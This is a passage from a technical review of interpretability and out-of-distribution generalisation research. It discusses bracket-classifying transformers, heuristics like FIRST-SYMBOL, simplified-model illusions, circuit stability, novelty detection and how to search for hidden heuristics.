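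The HANS results support the claim that, on the test's sentence pairs, BERT models trained on MNLI usually answer "entailment" when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, even if that is wrong. This is useful to know if a model's users write such sentences. They also show that a high MNLI score doesn't guarantee correct inference outside MNLI.

### From a mechanism on familiar inputs to behaviour on novel ones

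Looking inside a model doesn't avoid the problem if researchers test it only on familiar inputs. When Li and colleagues made every attention head in their bracket networks weight all preceding positions equally, accuracy hardly changed on familiar strings but often changed substantially on novel ones. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together.

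Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup circuits that make up for the damage on familiar strings but not on novel ones. However, a single mechanism could produce a similar result. If we remove the grass term from the farm classifier, the total for a cow on grass drops from +8 to +6 and the answer stays the same, while the total for a tapir on grass drops from +1 to −1 and the answer changes. The same damage matters more when the total is close to zero. Familiar accuracy also barely moved in most networks, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Comparing changes in the networks' internal scores would be more informative than comparing changes in accuracy.

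The results for particular types of attention head are harder to explain away. Li and colleagues found two types of head that track violations of NESTED, which are positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far. A *violation-detecting* head attends more to violations. A *sign-matching* head does this only if the string's last bracket is a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other positions.

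| String | Violations | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `())())` (familiar) | 3rd, 5th and 6th brackets | 3rd, 5th and 6th | 3rd, 5th and 6th |
| `())(((` (familiar) | 3rd bracket | 3rd | all except the 3rd |
| `())(()` (novel) | 3rd bracket | 3rd | all except the 3rd |

Every novel string ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last bracket is never a violation, and a sign-matching head should favour the non-violations. But 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on novel ones, so the sign-matching description was wrong for these heads on novel strings. No violation-detecting head switched to sign-matching.

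Both types of head were more common in networks that followed NESTED on novel strings, but ablating them had opposite effects. Flattening attention made networks with violation-detecting heads follow NESTED less and networks with sign-matching heads follow it *more*, so the sign-matching heads work against the rule. The effects were smaller but in the same directions when Li and colleagues flattened one head at a time.

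This result depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on novel strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either type tended to weaken NESTED. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would therefore have seen no sign that some of these heads work against the rule.

The reason is unknown. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads could be a side effect of learning NESTED, or that the heads malfunction on novel strings. They doubt that the heads are vestigial, because weight decay makes them more common. The reversal is also not general. In 59 networks that turn statements into questions, they ablated heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary verb. The average score on novel sentences changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

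### Copies that match only on familiar data

Researchers often make a network easier to understand by keeping only the strongest patterns in its internal signals. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a copy simplified in this way behaves like the original. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the right closing bracket in correctly nested strings with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The networks were perfect on familiar structures, almost perfect on new structures, and about 75% accurate on nesting deeper than they had seen in training.

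An attention head compares a *query* vector $q_i$ at the current position with a *key* vector $k_j$ at each earlier position, and gives more attention where the product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is larger. In these networks, each vector had 32 numbers. The simplified copy used

$$(Pq_i)\cdot(Pk_j)$$

where $P$ keeps only the few directions in which the vectors vary most on training strings. With just four directions, the copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures the two diverged considerably, because the original still got almost everything right and the copy didn't.

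The copies seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost finer detail. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even is enough to identify the level in a string with only two levels of nesting, since odd must mean level 1 and even level 2. In a deeper string, a copy with only that information can't distinguish level 3 from level 5.

Simplifying can also make a network look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues built another simplified copy that gave all its attention to the highest-scoring position. It matched the original closely except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate.

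They also found a gap in more realistic models, which had four layers and were trained to predict the next character in Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Simplifying one head that seems to help copy names from earlier in the code gave 75% agreement on Java and as little as 61% on the other languages. There was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because the surrounding code contains other clues to the right bracket.

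Fitting the copies to more varied data might close some of these gaps. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a simplified copy may drop a feature that matters on novel inputs because that feature is too weak a part of the signal. Their models were small, and they simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger gaps.

Later work on whole circuits has found that a circuit extracted from one version of a task can fail even on another version of the same task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, extracted circuits from three language models and measured how well each circuit reproduced the full model's preference for the right answer. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than no circuit. In one task, a model reads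 which object is in which box and has to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit extracted from questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task versions. In 43 pairs, the circuit for each version also worked on the other. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. They also extracted a single circuit from an equal mix of arithmetic and box questions. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on box questions, although the circuit for either task alone did badly on the other. A good score on a mixed sample can therefore hide two mechanisms, as it did with recalled facts and guesses.

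We can also infer more mechanisms than a model has. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) concludes that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence templates in a subject-verb agreement task. But circuits that look different can share a mechanism, and Bayat Makou and colleagues got different-looking circuits even when they repeated an extraction with words from the same frequency band. They also found that scoring a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its components, instead of only the selected connections, could raise its accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. We should therefore compare circuits by testing whether they work on each other's inputs, as Rai and colleagues did, rather than by how they look.

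Better methods may make circuits more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method for image classifiers that leaves out components whose role is sensitive to changes in the data. The circuits it found on ImageNet and on altered or unusual pictures generally overlapped more than those found by ordinary methods. On one set of anomalous images, though, the circuits from both the new and the ordinary methods varied widely.

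### Three meanings of "has learned the rule"

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "the model has learned rule R". It can mean that the model's answers agree with R on a stated set of inputs, that a mechanism inside the model computes R, or that R predicts what the model will do under new conditions.

Agreement is the easiest to check. The figures below are for a FIRST-SYMBOL network and follow from its scores and the strings in the two test sets.

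| Rule | Agreement on familiar strings | Agreement on novel strings |
|---|---|---|
| EQUAL-COUNT | at least 99% | about 45% |
| NESTED | at least 99% | about 55% |
| FIRST-SYMBOL | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| Equal counts *and* an opening bracket first | at least 99% | nearly 100% |

This network agrees with three rules on familiar strings, so it has learned all three if such agreement is enough to count as learning a rule. Only the combined rule fits both sets of strings, but that doesn't show that any component of the network computes it.

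To show that a mechanism computes a rule, researchers have to change something inside the network and check that its answers change as the rule implies. For EQUAL-COUNT, they might find an internal value that tracks the difference between the counts, set it to zero on a familiar False string that begins with an opening bracket, and see whether the answer becomes True. A mechanism can exist without controlling the answers. The networks that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned stopped giving the count of one letter but still contained much of the mechanism for counting it.

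Predicting a network's answers to new inputs tests a rule more strictly than matching the answers used to choose it. FIRST-SYMBOL and the combined rule fit the network's answers to the novel strings equally well, so comparing their predictions would require another kind of input, such as the string of twenty opening brackets.

### Realist and instrumentalist answers

Li and colleagues connect this question to an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the concepts in a good scientific theory, such as quarks, refer to things that exist, while instrumentalists see theories as tools for predicting what we observe. An instrumentalist would say that a network follows NESTED if that description predicts its answers, but a realist would want to know what the network's components compute.

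Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side, and the sign-matching heads are a good argument for it. These heads are useful evidence that a network follows NESTED, although they don't help it do so. The researchers compare this with genetics, where red hair is linked to how people respond to painkillers. The link is informative even if nobody knows the mechanism, and editing a single gene to find the cause can disturb unrelated processes.

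Realists can reply that knowing the mechanism often improves predictions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer altered prompts correctly. They first located an internal value that the model uses to solve a task on ordinary prompts. They then took this value from the model's run on each altered prompt and copied it into runs on ordinary prompts. If the answers changed as the mechanism implies, the researchers predicted that the model's answer to the altered prompt was right.

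This method gave the best predictions for 8 of the 10 kinds of alteration. On questions about prices with an unfamiliar currency symbol, it scored 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the best method that ignored the mechanism (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It works best on tasks whose mechanism researchers already understand, and it needs the model's internal state on the altered prompt. Huang and colleagues can therefore detect whether the familiar mechanism is working on a novel input, but they can't use this method to predict in advance whether it will work, or which heuristic will determine the answer if it doesn't.

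The realist and instrumentalist views disagree less than they seem to. A realist wants to know whether a bracket network applies the combined rule throughout or switches to FIRST-SYMBOL on unfamiliar strings. An instrumentalist should also want to know, because the two kinds of network would answer some untested strings differently.

The practical disagreement is about what evidence to trust before anyone has tested the model on out-of-distribution inputs. A known mechanism can suggest which inputs to test, but Friedman and colleagues show that our description of the mechanism may omit the part that matters on those inputs. A record of successful predictions avoids that problem, but it covers only the kinds of input on which someone has checked the predictions.

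### Naming the inputs

Whichever view we take, researchers who claim that a model has learned a rule should report which inputs they tested and how often the model's answers matched the rule. If they make a claim about the mechanism, they should also report what they changed inside the model and on which inputs.

| Loose claim | Claim that names the inputs |
|---|---|
| BERT relies on lexical overlap. | On HANS pairs where every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, BERT models trained on MNLI usually answered "entailment", even when that was wrong. |
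| Sign-matching heads carry out NESTED. | Two- and three-layer networks with heads that were sign-matching on novel strings tended to follow NESTED more closely on those strings after researchers flattened their attention. |
| The network has learned FIRST-SYMBOL. | On strings with equal counts that aren't nested, the network almost always answered True if the first bracket was an opening one and False otherwise. On held-out familiar strings, it agreed with EQUAL-COUNT at least 99% of the time. |

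## Can behaviour on novel inputs be predicted from familiar ones?

Behaviour on novel inputs can sometimes be predicted from behaviour on familiar ones. Researchers have used networks' attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict which rule the networks will follow on novel ones, and have worked out from a model's mechanism how to make it fail. But they first had to suspect a particular rule or know the mechanism, and none of these methods would have revealed the FIRST-SYMBOL heuristic. To find a heuristic that nobody suspects, researchers still have to test models on novel inputs built for that purpose.

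### Attention heads that forecast a rule

Li and colleagues looked at how much attention each head gives each bracket when the network produces its answer. A head tracks violations of NESTED in a string if every violation gets more attention than some cutoff and every other bracket gets less, or the reverse. They call a head *hierarchical* if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violating and non-violating brackets. Nearly all the hierarchical heads they found on familiar strings were the violation-detecting or sign-matching heads described earlier.

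They predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings would follow NESTED on novel ones. For the question task, they predicted that a network would follow the hierarchical rule if it had heads that attend strongly to the main clause's auxiliary verb. *Precision* is the share of networks predicted to follow a rule that do follow it. *Recall* is the share of networks following the rule that the method predicted would do so.

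| Task | Networks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 180, with two or three layers | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Turning statements into questions | 79, with six layers | 0.76 | 0.85 |

On the bracket task, networks that the method flagged almost always followed NESTED, but it missed about a third of the networks that did. Li and colleagues point out that a network can also implement the rule with nearly uniform attention, in which case the method has no such head to find.

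The question result is weaker than it looks. Of the 79 networks, 59 had the relevant head, and the published figures imply that about 45 of those followed the hierarchical rule, as did about 8 of the 20 without the head. Predicting that every network follows the rule would therefore have a precision of about 0.67, and predicting it only for networks with the head would raise this to only about 0.76.

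Li and colleagues also tested the bracket predictor on networks held out from the analysis. They measured how often it ranks a random NESTED network above a random non-NESTED one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they trained one predictor on five simple attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight, and another on only the number of layers, number of heads and weight decay.

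| Predictor | Held-out networks chosen at random | Held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If the predictor has already seen networks trained with the same settings, the settings alone are the best guide to behaviour on novel inputs, partly because a third of the networks have one layer and never follow NESTED. For a combination of settings that the predictor hasn't seen, the settings are almost useless, but the attention patterns still carry some information.

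### The networks this signal misses

One-layer networks have no hierarchical heads, and deeper networks have none in their first layer. This fits the earlier explanation of why NESTED needs more than one layer. The method therefore correctly predicts that no one-layer network will follow NESTED, but it can't distinguish the ones that follow EQUAL-COUNT from the ones that follow FIRST-SYMBOL. The training settings narrow the search only to the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay.

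Another internal signal might separate the two groups. None of the five attention statistics directly measures attention to the first bracket, and Li and colleagues tested them only as predictors of the hierarchical rules. But attention to the first bracket would be ambiguous evidence, because a network that counts brackets also has to read the first one.

Li and colleagues looked for heads that track nesting because they knew NESTED was a candidate rule. They had no such reason to look for components that track the first symbol.

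### A failure derived from a mechanism

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used a known mechanism to predict a failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The word "tin" and the space before it would bring the line to 46, so it fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line first. The model reads tokens rather than characters, so it has to learn to count characters.

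Some of the attention heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. When the researchers examined these heads on a wider range of text, they found that in records of code changes the heads sometimes attended to "@@", which marks the start of a changed section and so could be a sensible place to start counting. If the heads also attended to "@@" in ordinary prose, it should interfere with the count.

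Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the passage about aluminium without changing the line length. As predicted, the heads attended to "@@", and it disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 79%. They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely prediction. A few disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of these looked like code or delimiters. Pairs that distracted the heads more tended to have a larger effect on the prediction.

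Here, a cue that is useful in one familiar kind of text affects the answer in a novel combination. This differs from FIRST-SYMBOL because the heads also attend to "@@" in the code records, where the model presumably learned to do so. But the researchers did predict the failure from behaviour on familiar text. They have less evidence about how many failures this approach would miss, since they deliberately constructed one example and found the other disruptive pairs by trying them.

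A description of a mechanism may also stop fitting outside the range where researchers developed it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the character count as a position along a twisting curve in its internal state. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a language model's character counts with an idealised curve of this kind. The curve explained 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range was extended to 300.

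### Checking the mechanism on each new input

The method of Huang and colleagues described earlier, which copies an internal value from a novel prompt into ordinary ones, predicts whether a particular answer is right. Their comparison of it with a simple classifier shows why it helps to know which internal values the model uses. They trained the classifier to recognise right and wrong answers from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. On ordinary questions about prices, the classifier scored 0.96, on the same scale as above, and their method scored 0.91. On questions with an unfamiliar currency symbol, the classifier's score fell by about a third, while their method's score fell only slightly.

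Averaged over all the altered tasks, the method scored about 14% higher than earlier ones. Some values in early layers strongly affected the answer but were still poor predictors of whether it was right, probably because the model computes them correctly either way. The method has to run the model several times for each new prompt.

### Why these results don't conflict

Li and colleagues found that attention heads can predict a rule even when they work against it. Huang and colleagues found that internal values the model relies on are better predictors than values it doesn't rely on. The two findings are compatible because the first shows only that such heads can predict a rule, not that they predict it as well as other parts of the model.

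| | Prediction | Evidence | Compared across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Which rule a network mostly follows on novel inputs | Attention patterns on familiar inputs | Many networks |
| Gurnee and colleagues | That inserting "@@" will disrupt a model's count | What the counting heads attend to in familiar text | Inserted characters in one model |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether the answer to a given novel prompt is right | An internal value on that prompt, located using familiar ones | Prompts in one model |

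If training tends to produce a certain kind of head in networks that learn NESTED, that head is a useful sign that a network has learned the rule, whatever the head does. But a given network has the same head for every input, so researchers can't use its presence to predict which answers will be right. For that, they need something that varies between inputs and affects the answer.

Li and colleagues found that ablation on familiar inputs can be misleading about behaviour on novel ones. The other two papers don't contradict this, because both also ran their models on the novel inputs. A direct comparison would involve applying the method of Huang and colleagues to the bracket networks, whose mechanisms are still only partly understood.

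### Detecting that an input is novel

Some methods try to detect unfamiliar inputs without predicting what the model will do with them. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories without typos, then gave it stories with typos. They analysed the model's internal state using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite it as a sum of features. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than for clean text.

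They combined two signs of novelty in a single score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term measures how far the autoencoder's reconstruction $Dz$ is from the internal state $x$, relative to a typical error $s$. In the second term, $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which it is active. An active feature raises the score if it is rare in training and lowers it if it is common. With natural logarithms, the weight is about 4.6 for a feature active on 1% of examples, zero for one active on half, and about −2.2 for one active on 90%.

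The average score was 568.7 when half the words had typos and 527.9 for the same text without typos. When only 20% of words had typos, the scores overlapped a good deal with those for training text, so one score may not be enough to detect a mild change.

Suresh and colleagues also added typos to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. With typos in 5% of words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The number of active features in Llama rose as its accuracy fell, but this doesn't show that the extra features caused the mistakes. When the researchers trained Llama to make its features on error-filled transcripts resemble its features on clean text, its accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points on questions about the transcripts and about 8 points on clean text. Much of the gain may therefore have come from something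 other than better handling of novel inputs.

Such a score could show that a model is outside its familiar range, but not which rule will determine its answer. It could also miss the bracket heuristic, because if a network applies the combined rule to every string, its internal state for `)(()()` may contain only familiar features in an unfamiliar combination.

### Circuits that survive changes to the data

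The method of *Certified Circuits*, mentioned earlier, leaves out components whose role is sensitive to changes in the data. For image classifiers, it takes a set of pictures of one class, drops each picture with 60% probability, and extracts a circuit from the rest. It repeats this 1,000 times and keeps the components that appear in more than about 95% of the circuits.

This procedure comes with a guarantee that the decisions to include or exclude these components won't change after up to $r$ additions, removals or replacements of examples:

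$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

Here $\tau$ is the required consistency and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of dropping an example. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the fraction is about 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. With larger datasets, the guarantee can cover up to 59 changes.

The guarantee covers only the dataset used to find the circuit, but the paper also tested the circuits on novel inputs. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94%, ordinary circuits 60% and the full network 7%. These figures overstate how well the circuits recognise objects, because each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. Among the language tasks, the largest reduction in circuit size was on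 the task of completing a date range with a later year in GPT-2 small, where certified circuits used 80% fewer connections with no loss of accuracy.

A stable circuit could still omit a hidden heuristic. If FIRST-SYMBOL is a leftover that the model doesn't need for familiar strings, a method that extracts circuits from those strings would probably leave it out. Certifying the circuit would then make researchers more confident in it, even though it omits the component responsible for the model's answers on novel strings.

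### How to search for a hidden heuristic

A more direct approach is to find questions that the training data leave open and test how the model answers them. The bracket task is an example.

One approach is to list the cues that never vary independently in training. In the bracket data, every string with equal counts begins with an opening bracket, ends with a closing one and has no violations. Strings with unequal counts vary in all three respects. So a network is never trained on a string that has equal counts but begins with a closing bracket, ends with an opening one or has a violation in between.

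We can build inputs that vary in their first and last brackets, which divide the equal-count strings that aren't nested into four groups. EQUAL-COUNT returns True for all four groups and NESTED returns False for all four. The table shows three other rules, including LAST-SYMBOL, which returns True if the string ends with a closing bracket, and BOTH-ENDS, which returns True only if the string also starts with an opening bracket.

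| Example | Share of novel strings with 20 brackets | FIRST-SYMBOL | LAST-SYMBOL | BOTH-ENDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `())(()` | 19% | True | True | True |
| `())()(` | 26% | True | False | False |
| `)(()()` | 26% | False | True | False |
| `)()()(` | 29% | False | False | False |

FIRST-SYMBOL and LAST-SYMBOL both score 55% by the NESTED standard, but they differ in the share of True answers in each group. BOTH-ENDS scores 81%, so it would be easy to mistake for an imperfect version of NESTED. A network could combine BOTH-ENDS with counting and still classify every familiar string correctly. Nobody has reported such a network, but the deeper networks with scores near 80% would be worth checking.

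The test should also include rare strings with *unequal* counts, such as the earlier string of twenty opening brackets, to distinguish the combined rule from a fallback.

**Compare several seeds.** If a share $p$ of networks uses the heuristic, the chance that $m$ independently trained networks include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

Among one-layer networks without weight decay, 18 of 30 followed FIRST-SYMBOL, so $p$ is about 0.6. Testing one such network would miss the heuristic 40% of the time, and testing five would miss it about 1% of the time. But across all 270 networks $p$ is about 0.07, and a random sample would need about 44 networks to have a 95% chance of including one that follows the heuristic. It therefore helps to vary the depth and weight decay as well as the seed.

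**Tests should measure scores as well as answers.** For the bracket networks, the swap test described earlier would show whether the first symbol changes the internal score on familiar strings. But swapping the first and last brackets also changes the last symbol and may introduce violations. Swapping the first bracket with different later ones helps separate these effects.

These steps can still miss a cue that isn't on the list. Li and colleagues found FIRST-SYMBOL without such a list, by comparing the networks' answers string by string. Researchers can make the same comparison on any set of novel inputs, then look for what the inputs with the same answers have in common. Developers can rarely afford to train a large language model several times, but they can compare several fine-tuned copies of it. That would reveal differences that arise in fine-tuning, but it could miss a heuristic that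 all the copies share from pretraining.
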